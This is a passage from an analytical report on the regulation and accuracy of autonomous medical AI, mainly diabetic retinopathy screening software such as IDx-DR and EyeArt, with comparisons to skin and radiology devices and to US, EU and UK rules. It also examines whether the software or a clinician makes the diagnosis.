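| What testing must show | How accurate the software is | How accurate the software is, and that doctors are more accurate with it than without it |
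| Minimum sensitivity | None in the rule | 90% for lesions with a high potential to spread, unless the company can justify less |
| Results for different groups of patients | Not in the rule | Required, including by age and skin type |
| Study after the device goes on sale | Not in the rule | Required unless the FDA decides it is unnecessary |
| Main warning | Screening diagnosis only; follow-up care is critical | Not a standalone diagnostic and not for confirming a diagnosis |

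The two sets of controls probably differ partly because of when they were written. The FDA wrote the retinal controls in 2018 and the skin controls after a panel had spent two days debating bias, real-world performance and missed cancers. If the FDA wrote a rule for autonomous retinal software today, it might well include some of the skin requirements.

### DermaSensor

Primary care doctors already had their own Class II skin device before the 2026 order. The FDA granted DermaSensor's De Novo request in January 2024 and created a separate device type for it, 878.1830. The FDA's *Product Classification* page describes the type as a "second-read" device for physicians without training in skin cancer. The doctor must first examine the lesion and find it suspicious.

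Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes a handheld device for examining skin lesions. The doctor touches the tip of the probe to the lesion, the probe shines white light into the skin, and software analyzes the light that scatters back. The screen shows "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and an "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles cancer. The device is meant to help doctors decide whether to refer patients aged 40 and over to a dermatologist. The label rules out using it for screening or as the only basis for a decision.

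DermaSensor's main study covered 1,579 lesions at 22 primary care centers. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers and other high-risk lesions, but cleared only 20.7% of the harmless ones. In a later company study, 108 primary care doctors looked at pictures of 50 lesions with and without the device's result. With it, they would have caught more cancers (sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4%) but also referred more people with harmless lesions (specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%).

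The doctors' specificity was still higher than the device's, and the FDA thought the doctors' judgment might partly make up for the false alarms. The two figures come from different sets of lesions, so the comparison is rough. The device's result can also mislead a doctor who makes the final decision. In another study, doctors made a decision, saw the device's result and then decided again. In 248 cases they corrected a failure to refer a patient with cancer, but in 49 they dropped a correct referral.

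DermaSensor and IDx-DR both help decide which primary care patients should see a specialist, yet the FDA treats them very differently. DermaSensor examines a lesion only after a doctor has picked it. An equivalent of IDx-DR for the skin would check any mole, including ones that nobody was worried about. On the first day of the FDA's 2022 panel (*General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel*, 2022), an agency official pointed out that each mole checked this way would be much less likely to be cancer, so the device might need a different balance of sensitivity and specificity. He also noted that some companies wanted to sell such tools to the public as phone apps. As of March 2026, the FDA had not authorized any.

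### Why the retinal software got there first

Timing largely explains why MelaFind and Nevisense were placed in Class III. MelaFind's maker applied in June 2009, three years before Congress let companies request De Novo classification directly. Until then, a company first had to submit a 510(k) and have the FDA reject it. Nevisense's maker applied in December 2015, when the direct route existed, but by then the nearest comparable device was in Class III. Both devices stayed in Class III until the FDA reclassified them, about a decade after its first review.

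Software that marks possible tumors on a mammogram to assist the radiologist reading it became eligible for Class II only in January 2020, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. IDx-DR therefore also entered Class II before some radiologists' aids.

DermaSensor's classification is the clearest sign that the classes did not match risk. For more than two years, this aid for doctors without training in skin cancer was in Class II while two aids for dermatologists were in Class III, with no obvious medical reason for the difference.

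The FDA did have medical reasons for its decision on IDx-DR. It expected the disease's slow progression and repeat screening to limit the harm of a missed case. The trial supports the point about slow progression fairly well. The software detected everyone whose disease was at level 43 or above on the research scale, so the cases it missed were mostly close to the threshold, where a year's delay probably does little harm. Macular edema is the exception, because it can threaten central vision directly. The software missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed it at the center of the macula. The sample is too small to estimate a miss rate, but the misses are a concern.

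The argument from repeat screening is weaker than it sounds. If every test had an independent 13% chance of missing the disease, two tests in a row would both miss it less than 2% of the time. But IDx's own repeatability study suggests that the tests are not independent. Nearly everyone got the same result on all ten examinations, so a retina that the software gets wrong once will probably get the same wrong answer again if it hasn't changed. Repeat screening helps mainly because the disease gets worse until the software can see it. (The study had only 24 participants, and their examinations could be as little as 15 minutes apart, so it can't show what happens over a year.)

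Skin and retinal software differ more in the harm their errors can cause. A patient with a missed melanoma may find out only after it has spread. A false alarm about a mole can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, whereas a false alarm from IDx-DR leads to an eye examination the patient should have every year anyway. These are good reasons to demand more of autonomous skin software than of autonomous retinal software, but not to demand more of an aid that a dermatologist is free to ignore.

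The harm from a missed case also depends on what would have happened without the device. Many of the people whom IDx-DR tests would otherwise have had no eye examination that year, so a missed case leaves them little worse off, unless the clear result persuades them to skip an appointment they would have kept. MelaFind patients are already seeing a dermatologist, who might have biopsied the mole if the device had not given it a low score. The FDA listed better access to screening as IDx-DR's main benefit, and this is probably the best argument for the agency's decision. The argument would be much weaker in a country like Scotland, which has a national grading program.

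When the FDA said in 2026 that standalone use is riskier, it was comparing two ways of using the same skin devices. This is consistent with its 2018 decision. Autonomous use makes a device riskier for a given disease, but the FDA has no rule that autonomous software belongs in Class III.

### Radiology software that raises an alert

Stroke alerts and similar tools have their own rule, section 892.2080 (eCFR). The software may notify a chosen list of clinicians when a scan looks urgent. It may not mark or point to a place on the image, or remove any scan from the radiologist's queue.

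This permission is narrow because the specialist gets no marked finding to rely on and still has to make the diagnosis. To match the software's limited role, the special controls require the company to show that triage works, for example that the right clinicians open urgent scans sooner, and how accurate the software is by itself.

Other radiology software in Class II can do more with the image, but only alongside a clinician:

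- Medical image analyzers (892.2070) highlight possible abnormalities. They are not for triage or for recommending a diagnosis.
- Diagnostic software for suspicious lesions (892.2060) describes a lesion that someone has already identified, and the clinician makes the decisions.
- Combined detection and diagnosis software (892.2090) finds and describes abnormalities, but does not replace a clinician's full review.

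Retinal software such as IDx-DR can clear a patient without a specialist being due to read the photographs, which none of the four radiology rules allows. Software like Vara's, which reports normal mammograms without a radiologist, would not fit those rules either. To sell it in the United States, the company would probably need a new De Novo classification or a premarket approval.

Oversight of the radiology tools could become even lighter. In December 2025, the FDA published a petition asking it to exempt all four types from premarket notification under certain conditions, and invited comments until February 27, 2026 (FDA, 2025). An exemption would let companies that met the conditions sell such software without a 510(k) review. The petition does not cover retinal diagnostic software.

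### Software that diagnoses, drives or informs

The FDA's classes depend heavily on the history of each device type. A 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, is more systematic. It sorts medical software by the patient's condition and by what the software's information is used for.

At the top is information that treats or diagnoses, meaning that someone will act on it immediately or soon. Information that "drives" clinical management helps with a diagnosis or guides the next step, for instance by sorting patients by urgency. Information that "informs" management gives a clinician background or options and doesn't call for prompt action. The categories run from I, the lowest impact, to IV. The European Union's official guidance on software borrows the same grid for its own device classes, which are I, IIa,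 IIb and III:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Category IV; EU Class III | Category III; EU Class IIb | Category II; EU Class IIa |
| Serious | Category III; EU Class IIb | Category II; EU Class IIa | Category I; EU Class IIa |
| Not serious | Category II; EU Class IIa | Category I; EU Class IIa | Category I; EU Class IIa |

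Autonomous retinal software is hard to classify. The forum counts screening for a disease as diagnosing it, which would make IDx-DR diagnostic software. But it counts identifying early signs of disease as driving management, and a result that sends the patient to an eye doctor seems to fit that description too. The first reading seems better, because a patient with a negative result isn't screened again for a year and nobody else looks at the images. If diabetic retinopathy is a serious condition but not a critical one, that reading puts the software in Category III.

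A stroke alert drives management of a critical condition, so it is in Category III as well. A melanoma aid for dermatologists probably belongs there too. This grid puts a skin device that only advises in the same category as a retinal device that works alone, because the skin device has a smaller role but deals with a deadlier disease. The FDA has also had the two in the same class since April 2026.

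### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent certification company, called a notified body, must assess any product in Class IIa or higher before it goes on sale.

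The EU's Rule 11 classifies software by the possible consequences of the decisions it informs, so software that assists a clinician and an autonomous device for the same disease can end up in the same class. The rule also leaves a lot open to interpretation. Vision loss is often irreversible, so a literal reading could put retinal software in Class III, but the table in the EU's guidance points to Class IIb.

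Cancer software with similar roles can end up in different European risk classes. DERM, skin-lesion software from the London company Skin Analytics, can clear patients without a dermatologist and was certified in Class III in 2025. Vara's mammography software also clears people without a specialist, and a missed breast cancer can kill too, but it is certified in Class IIb. The lower class may partly reflect the software's restriction to organized screening programs, where women come back for another mammogram. The FDA made much the same argument for IDx-DR.

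Great Britain's rules are older and generally more lenient toward software because they still derive from the EU directives that the Medical Device Regulation replaced. DERM reached British hospitals as a Class IIa device, two classes below its later European certification, though it did the same kind of work. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, plans to raise the classes for software and bring them closer to the international categories. In the meantime, Great Britain also accepts devices with European certification.

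The EU's AI Act also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. This covers nearly all diagnostic software, whether or not it works autonomously. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. This oversight doesn't require a doctor to approve each result, so the Act doesn't prohibit autonomous screening. These requirements were to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028.

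## How accurate the results are when no clinician reads the image

The FDA's rule for retinal software sets no minimum accuracy, so readers can judge how well a device works only from its own studies. In most of these studies, the software found nearly all advanced retinopathy. The results varied much more for milder disease and false alarms, partly because the researchers set different thresholds for referral and checked the software against different human experts.

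### The IDx-DR trial

The founding evidence is the trial that supported IDx-DR's authorization. Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no eye symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the software, and a specialist reading center graded a better set taken by professionals. IDx paid for the trial, but according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the data were final.

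Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 had no grade from the reading center and 33 had no result from the software. That left 819:

| | More than mild retinopathy, according to the reading center | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software had a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's main figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the deliberate recruitment of people with high blood sugar. Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (about 1 in 23) had the disease.

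Both results beat the preset targets of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but sensitivity did so only narrowly. Its confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could easily be below 85%. The formal statistical test didn't rule that out, because it only checked whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%.

In the worst case, where the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reading-center grade, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The FDA's decision summary, copied by Innolitics, also gives 80.7%, but describes a calculation with 35 ungraded people who all had the disease. At least one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

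The summary is also inconsistent about how many people got no result from the software, giving 33 in one place and 38 in another. The difference barely changes the share who got a result, which is 96.1% if 33 is correct and 95.6% if 38 is.

It matters more what happens to the 10 people who had more than mild retinopathy but got no result. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, which is the label's advice when a retest doesn't help, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) reach a specialist's waiting list. If the clinic does nothing, only 173 (83%) do. Referring everyone without a result would also lower the share of healthy people who avoid a referral, from about 90% to 86% with the lower count.

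The trial's results are more reassuring for severe disease. Based on photographs alone, 38 people had retinopathy or macular edema that needed an eye doctor's immediate attention, and the software flagged 37 of them. When the researchers also counted edema visible only on the cross-sectional scan, the software flagged 47 of 51 people.

### Trials of the later devices

EyeArt, the second device on the American market, had higher sensitivity and lower specificity. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports on 893 people at 15 primary care and eye care sites. The device met both preset targets, which Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy* lists as 90% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

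Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe the three trials of AEYE-DS in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Most of the authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS. The first trial used a tabletop camera, and the other two used a handheld one.

| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) | Positive results that were correct | Gave a result |
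|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 87% (82–91) | 91% (88–93) | 73% | 96% |
| EyeArt, counted by eye | 96% (92–99) | 85% (83–87) | Not in the trial's abstract | 87% of eyes without drops, 97% after drops |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop camera | 93% (83–97) | 91% (88–94) | 60% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, first trial | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) | 68% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, second trial | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) | 53% | 99% |

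This table gives only weak evidence that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues' device is more sensitive than IDx-DR, although they present it that way. Their percentages imply that only 57 people in the tabletop trial had the disease and that the software missed 4 of them. Two or three more misses would have brought its sensitivity close to IDx-DR's. The first handheld trial also re-examined 317 people from the tabletop trial, so the paper's total of more than 1,200 patients seems to count them twice.

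The EyeArt figures need a different adjustment because they are per eye, while a clinic refers people. A patient with two healthy eyes has two chances of a false alarm. If errors in the two eyes were unrelated, a 15% false alarm rate per eye would become 28% per person. The errors are surely related to some extent, so the real rate for such patients is probably between 15% and 28%.

EyeArt's trial included specialist retina practices as well as primary care sites, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Retinal Physician's *Artificial Intelligence Brings DR Screening Beyond Eye Care Practices* explains that the FDA relied on the participants from primary care and general ophthalmology sites for its clearance decision. That article gives the trial's results as 96% and 88%.

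A cheaper camera can make the results much less accurate. In the 2023 study of LumineticsGo, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the single handheld picture of each eye had less contrast and showed less of the retina than IDx-DR's pictures. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work for a competitor and so have an interest in reporting its weaknesses, quote the device's sensitivity as 81% and its specificity as 82%. For disease that threatened vision, sensitivity was only 77%. Taking one picture per eye can't fully explain the lower accuracy, because AEYE-DS does the same.

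### Results from screening programs

The trials left out people with blurred vision, known retinopathy or earlier eye treatment, and operators could retake photographs several times. Screening programs photograph a wider range of people in less time and produce far more data.

EyeArt did well in early studies. Heydon and colleagues ran it on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in the English program and found a sensitivity of 95.7% for disease that needed referral, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues tested it on photographs from 101,710 visits to 404 primary care clinics in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (2019). The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that sensitivity and specificity were both about 91% in that study. Several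 of Bhaskaranand's co-authors worked for EyeArt's maker, and both studies used images that clinics had already collected.

A 2021 study compared seven algorithms from five companies, including one with FDA approval, on 311,604 retinal photographs of 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. On a sample that experts had regraded more carefully, most of the algorithms did no better than the veterans' health service's human graders, although two had higher sensitivity. One algorithm detected only 74% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which new blood vessels grow, and the human graders did significantly better.

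The researchers had every algorithm analyze every photograph, including poor ones that would have led the software to request another picture in a clinic. This probably explains some of these results. But the algorithms' results on the same photographs differed by as much as 35 percentage points, so good results for one product are weak evidence that another will perform well.

The largest independent comparison, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, came from North East London in 2025. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies, and eight took part, including EyeArt's maker but not IDx-DR's. The researchers, who had no commercial stake in the products, ran all eight systems on the same 1.2 million images, taken after dilation, and had complete grades for 201,438 screening visits. They compared the systems' results with the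 screening program's final human grades.

| | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | Referable disease flagged, patients 75 and over | Visits without referable disease flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 97.5% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 93.7% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 88.9% | 44.0% |
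| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 82.2% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 76.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 81.9% | 24.6% |

All eight systems caught at least 95% of proliferative disease. Most of the variation came from patients with mild retinopathy and signs of disease in the macula. England refers these patients, but some of the systems often cleared them. Few of the missed cases were urgent. Of 18,887 cases with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed 5 to 24 that the program had referred urgently to ophthalmology for retinopathy.

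The last column looks alarming partly because many of the patients counted as false alarms did have some retinopathy. The systems counted any sign of the disease as positive, while England refers patients only from a more severe stage. EyeArt flagged 84.5% of patients whose retinopathy was too mild for referral, and all of those flags count as false alarms. The difference in thresholds doesn't explain why it also flagged 26.4% of patients in whom graders saw no retinopathy.

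Differences in national definitions also make results harder to compare. Level 35 on the research scale is "more than mild" in the American trials, but England includes it in its mildest grade. The same correct reading of a level 35 retina can therefore count as a true positive in an American trial and a false positive in an English one.

Rudnicka and colleagues proposed using the software as a first filter, with human graders checking whatever it flags. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a grader's time, but without graders it uses up a specialist appointment. EyeArt flagged 48.5% of all visits at the setting they tested, so an autonomous service using that setting would have sent almost half of its patients to the eye hospital. Six of the eight systems had another setting that produced fewer false alarms but also caught less disease. These results are good evidence that the software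 can find retinopathy, but much weaker evidence that it can decide alone who needs a specialist.

A human check can remove many of the false alarms. At Stanford, Dow and colleagues had specialists review the software's output and reached a specificity of 98.2% with a sensitivity of 95.5%, according to Kim and colleagues. None of the autonomous trials matched both figures, but adding human review means losing the immediate answer that makes the devices attractive in primary care.

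### Whether the software beats a human grader

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did as well as or better than the program's first-line graders on moderate to severe and proliferative disease. The graders called 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy cases referable, and the systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5%.

That comparison favors the software, because a system got credit for detecting any retinopathy, while a grader had to judge it severe enough to refer. The paper also reports how often the graders noted any retinopathy. By that measure, their figure rises to 98.4% for proliferative disease and is 99.4% for the stage just before it. At each stage, only three of the eight systems did better.

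There is also a bias in the other direction, which the authors acknowledge. A second person checks only 10% of the images that the first grader considers free of retinopathy, so for most of them the first grader's opinion is also the reference standard, and any mistake goes unnoticed. On balance, the best systems seem roughly as good as a trained grader at spotting serious disease, but the claim that all eight are as good is too generous.

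A clinic could combine the software's reading of photographs with an eye chart test. When the researchers also counted anyone with eyesight of 6/12 (20/40) or worse as positive, the systems' sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 87% to 99%, and the share of visits flagged rose only slightly.

### Older patients, ethnic groups and unreadable images

Age has the most consistent effect on accuracy. MONA caught 90% of referable disease in patients under 30 and 76% in those 75 or older. EyeArt's sensitivity barely fell with age, but its false alarm rate rose from 32% in patients aged 30 to 44 to 56% in the oldest group. This is probably because cataracts and small pupils spoil photographs. Human graders also miss more disease in older patients. In two London programs, first-line graders recognized over 99% of active proliferative disease as referable in the youngest patients and about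 92% in the oldest.

Differences between ethnic groups were smaller and did not consistently favor one group. Retmarker detected 88% of referable disease in White patients and 80% in Black patients. EyeArt was slightly more sensitive in Black patients but also gave them more false alarms (48%, compared with 36% for White patients). For the more severe stages, a system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points across groups.

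London's program is unusually well suited to comparing accuracy across ethnic groups, because about a third of its patients are White, two-fifths are South Asian and a sixth are Black, and the researchers chose the sample size to compare those groups. The American trials were too small for this. The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but with only 25 missed cases in total, a fairly large effect could have gone undetected.

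The paper's table shows that the researchers couldn't analyze results for 73 people, 34 of whom were Black. The 73 included about 13% of the Black participants and 6% of everyone else. The paper reports that race did not differ significantly between the analyzed and unanalyzed groups, but a simple comparison of Black participants with all others shows a gap that chance would rarely produce. The software is not necessarily at fault, because the 73 included people whose professional photographs the reading center could not grade. Still, accuracy figures that leave these people out cover a smaller share of Black participants than of others.

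Unreadable images are especially dangerous when the software treats them as readable. Judging from Rudnicka and colleagues' figures, human graders found the images ungradable at about 5,600 of the London visits. EyeArt flagged more than 95% of these visits, but MONA flagged fewer than 40% and cleared the rest. Some of those images may have been good enough for software to grade, but a patient whose cataract hides the retina needs an examination regardless of the software's result.

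In everyday American practice, getting no result is the more common problem. The success rate was 72% in the Massachusetts clinics and 96% to 99% in the trials, but the trials used dilating drops and repeated attempts. Only 76% of participants in the IDx-DR trial did not need drops, which is close to the Massachusetts rate, so a plausible explanation for the lower rate is that busy clinics skip them. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues claim that only eye care providers can give the drops, but primary care staff gave them in the IDx-DR trial. AEYE-DS needed drops for 10% to 12% of participants. If that holds up outside the company's studies, it could matter more to a clinic than a few points of sensitivity.

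There is still little independent evidence from clinics that already rely on the software. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, note that researchers have published little about accuracy after deployment. To study it, they sampled about 1% of the photographs from a working service at Aravind Eye Hospital, an approach that other services could copy.

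### The reading center and the eye doctor

Comparing the software with a reading center is a stricter test than comparing it with the eye doctor a patient would otherwise have seen. The center's readers work from wide, three-dimensional photographs, with no patient waiting. In the IDx-DR trial, their photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's did, so some of the disease the software missed may have been outside the area it was shown.

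An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, compared with 87% in the trial. One reason is that the laboratory experts judged the same images as the software, so disease outside the frame did not count as missed. The trial also had novices take the images and included a more typical mix of patients. Laboratory figures for any of these devices are probably too high by a similar amount.

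Ophthalmologists miss many cases when measured against the same standard. The IDx-DR paper cites three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into patients' eyes had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The review *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* reports that Lim and colleagues compared ophthalmologists directly with the EyeArt software in 521 patients. The software's sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 96% and the ophthalmologists' was 27%, but the ophthalmologists had a higher specificity, 99% compared with 88%.

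Given those figures, the software would look much less accurate if judged by what specialists find than by what a reading center finds. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease according to a reading center. EyeArt would flag 96 of them, plus 108 people without it. If ophthalmologists then examined all 204 and performed as they did in Lim's study, they would find the disease in about 27. The clinic would conclude that 13% of the flagged patients had the disease, while the reading center would put the figure at 47%. In practice, a doctor who knows that the software flagged a patient may look harder and find the disease more often.

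Most of the disagreement probably concerns disease near the threshold, where a few small hemorrhages separate "mild" from "more than mild", rather than disease that is causing blindness. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends only more frequent follow-up for moderate retinopathy without macular edema, so missing it is usually less serious than the ophthalmologists' low percentage suggests. According to the review, however, a few ophthalmologists missed vision-threatening cases, while EyeArt missed none.

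The software can appear almost perfect when ophthalmologists are the reference standard. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists' assessments of 498 people in the Canary Islands and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 93.5%. Such a comparison doesn't count disease that both the doctor and the software miss as an error, and it counts disease that only the software finds as a false alarm. Kim and colleagues cite work by Krause and colleagues showing that the same output can be right or wrong depending on which expert is asked.

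The reading center also missed disease in the IDx-DR trial, where its readers recognized from photographs only 6 of the 19 cases of swelling at the center of the macula that the scans showed. The software flagged 16 of these patients, but it too had only flat photographs, so it most likely flagged them because of other damage in the same eyes. A device that matched the photographic standard perfectly could still miss some of the swelling that a specialist with a scanner would find.

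An eye doctor looks for more than diabetic damage. In the same trial, the reading center noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people, and the software cleared 6 of them. It also cleared 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The researchers rightly didn't count these as errors, because the software isn't intended to detect either disease, but a full eye examination might have found them.

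Accuracy measured against a reading center therefore shows that the software recognizes retinopathy, often better than a doctor does in a routine examination, but not that the test benefits patients. The pivotal trials of IDx-DR and EyeArt compared results from a single round of examinations and did not track who was treated or who kept their sight. Those outcomes also depend on whether people with positive results reach a specialist.

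## Who makes the final diagnosis

People who know IDx-DR well describe its result in different ways. The FDA authorized the device to "detect" retinopathy, but *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* says the agency authorized it "to diagnose" the disease. Abramoff and colleagues write of a "direct diagnostic recommendation", which could mean either. Hanhart and colleagues call IDx-DR a diagnostic AI but say that such devices identify patients for referral "rather than rendering final diagnoses". Some of this is loose wording, but "diagnosis" also covers several acts, and the same person doesn't always perform them all.

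### Four meanings of "diagnosis"

Take the 58-year-old woman who has her retinas photographed at her family doctor's clinic. Diagnosing her could mean any of these:

- detecting a sign, such as a small hemorrhage in the retina
- naming a disease, by concluding that the signs amount to more than mild diabetic retinopathy
- confirming the disease by examining the eye itself, perhaps with a scan of the macula
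- deciding what to do, which may be to treat her, to check again in a few months or to look no further for now

IDx-DR detects signs and names a disease in separate steps. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, it has separate detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels), and another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result for the patient. The clinic gets only that result, with advice to refer or rescreen. The software doesn't examine the eye itself or choose a treatment.

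The final diagnosis is the finding on which someone bases a decision to treat or to look no further for now. *Conceptual scaffolding for the philosophy of medicine* calls diagnosis the "epistemic hinge" for decisions because it determines what treatment, if any, the patient gets. The diagnosis is final only until the next test. *The poverty of diagnostic essentialism* questions whether a diagnosis is ever an endpoint and treats it as part of a process. This view fits retinopathy, which usually develops over years, so a clear result is good for only about twelve months.

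### The argument that the software diagnoses

IDx-DR is autonomous "in that a computer makes the diagnosis, not a human", writes Robeznieks, in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, an article on the American Medical Association's website. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A diagnosis is a conclusion about whether a patient has a particular disease, reached by interpreting evidence about that patient.
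2. The software interprets the photographs and reaches such a conclusion.
3. No person interprets the photographs before the clinic gets the result.
4. So the software makes the diagnosis.

In *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, a paper about health records, Hogan and Ceusters (2016) set out to define diagnosis precisely enough to separate it from guesses and secondhand reports. On their account, a diagnosis is the conclusion of a process that starts from a "clinical picture" of the patient, draws on some representation of the disease and its signs, and ends in a statement that the patient has a certain type of disease. A fortune-teller who uses a man's horoscope to conclude, correctly, that he has diabetes has therefore made a lucky guess rather than a diagnosis.

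Hogan and Ceusters test the definition on an invented patient, Mr. Jones, who has type 2 diabetes. In one scenario, a medical student examines him, types the findings into an expert system and copies its answer into his record. They conclude that the system made the diagnosis. They also allow a clinical picture to consist of a single kind of finding, such as an image, so IDx-DR can qualify even though it analyzes only photographs. It fits the definition fairly well because it has separate detectors for hemorrhages and other signs.

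One objection is that diagnosis takes more than reading one test. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that AI should be an "informant, not arbiter", because a doctor gathers evidence, tests hypotheses and gathers more, starting before the patient speaks. IDx-DR doesn't do this, and it would give the same result whether or not a patient mentioned blurred vision.

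But this objection would also rule out some diagnoses that pathologists make. Hogan and Ceusters point out that one type of abnormal cell, seen under a microscope, can be enough to diagnose Hodgkin's lymphoma. A pathologist who recognizes those cells may never meet the patient, but few people would deny that he has made a diagnosis. Gathering evidence widely is a good way to reach a diagnosis when the problem is unclear, but a diagnosis doesn't require it.

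Precision is a bigger problem for the software. Hogan and Ceusters expect a diagnosis to be specific enough to treat the patient appropriately and give a reasonable prognosis. A positive result from IDx-DR is not that specific, because "more than mild" retinopathy includes both patients who only need more frequent check-ups and patients who need immediate evaluation. Nobody could responsibly start laser treatment based on it.

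A negative result arguably does not have this problem. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly follow-up for people with either no retinopathy or mild retinopathy, so the clinic doesn't need to know which of the two a patient has. This seems right if the patient has no other symptoms. Hogan and Ceusters' formal definition of diagnosis covers only the presence of a disease, but they note that in clinical medicine, concluding that a person is healthy also counts as a diagnosis.

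The software does diagnose in the sense of naming a disease or ruling it out. Michael Abramoff, who founded IDx, said in a talk reported in Modern Retina's *FDA decision changes scope of healthcare delivery* that the system "makes a diagnosis by itself". That claim fits the patients the software clears better than those it flags. Positive results get the attention, but a doctor still has most of the diagnosing to do after one.

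### The argument that the specialist diagnoses

Many people in public health would say that the software doesn't diagnose anyone, because screening and diagnosis are different activities:

1. Screening picks out people who may have a disease, and diagnosis establishes whether they have it.
2. The device screens people.
3. The people it flags go to an eye specialist, who examines them and decides on treatment.
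4. So the specialist makes the diagnosis.

ScotPHO's *Screening*, a guide from Scotland's public health observatory, distinguishes screening from diagnostic testing. Screening looks for early disease or risk factors in apparently healthy people. Diagnostic testing establishes whether people with symptoms or a positive screening result have the disease, as a basis for treatment decisions. WHO's *Diabetic Retinopathy screening* (2020) likewise states that the purpose of retinopathy screening is to find people at higher risk of sight-threatening disease so that they can be offered early treatment.

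The distinction is an old one. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traces the history of the ten screening principles that Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner published through the WHO in 1968. One of them says that "facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available", which only makes sense if the diagnosis comes after the screening test. The FDA's required warning that retinal software gives "a screening diagnosis only" seems to rest on the same idea. (The IDx-DR label confuses matters by sending patients with positive results to an eye care provider for "further screening and treatment", as if the specialist were screening them as well.)

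AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, from a Canadian public health textbook, calls the difference between a screening test and a diagnostic test "subtle" and says it can be defined by the risk of the person being tested. A person being screened has no symptoms and about average risk, while a person being diagnosed already has symptoms or signs that point to the disease. On this view, the same reading of the same photograph could be screening for one patient and diagnosis for another, so the term "screening device" describes the patients IDx-DR is used on more than what the software does.

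A patient's prior risk affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. Hanhart and colleagues put the positive predictive value of autonomous AI screening systems at 12% to 51% when 10% to 15% of patients have the disease. At those values, about half or more of positive results are wrong, so they need confirmation before anyone acts on them, whatever the test is called. This is a strong argument for having a specialist make the final diagnosis when the result is positive.

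It is much less useful for people whose results are negative. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that they make up 85% to 90% of those screened, and that the specialist may never meet them. A specialist can't have diagnosed people he has never examined and whose photographs he has never seen.

Someone who holds this view could answer that these people have no diagnosis, only a negative screening test, which is consistent and matches how doctors talk. But the clinic has still decided not to look any further for a year, and the software's finding was its only basis for that decision.

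### The argument that the ordering clinician diagnoses

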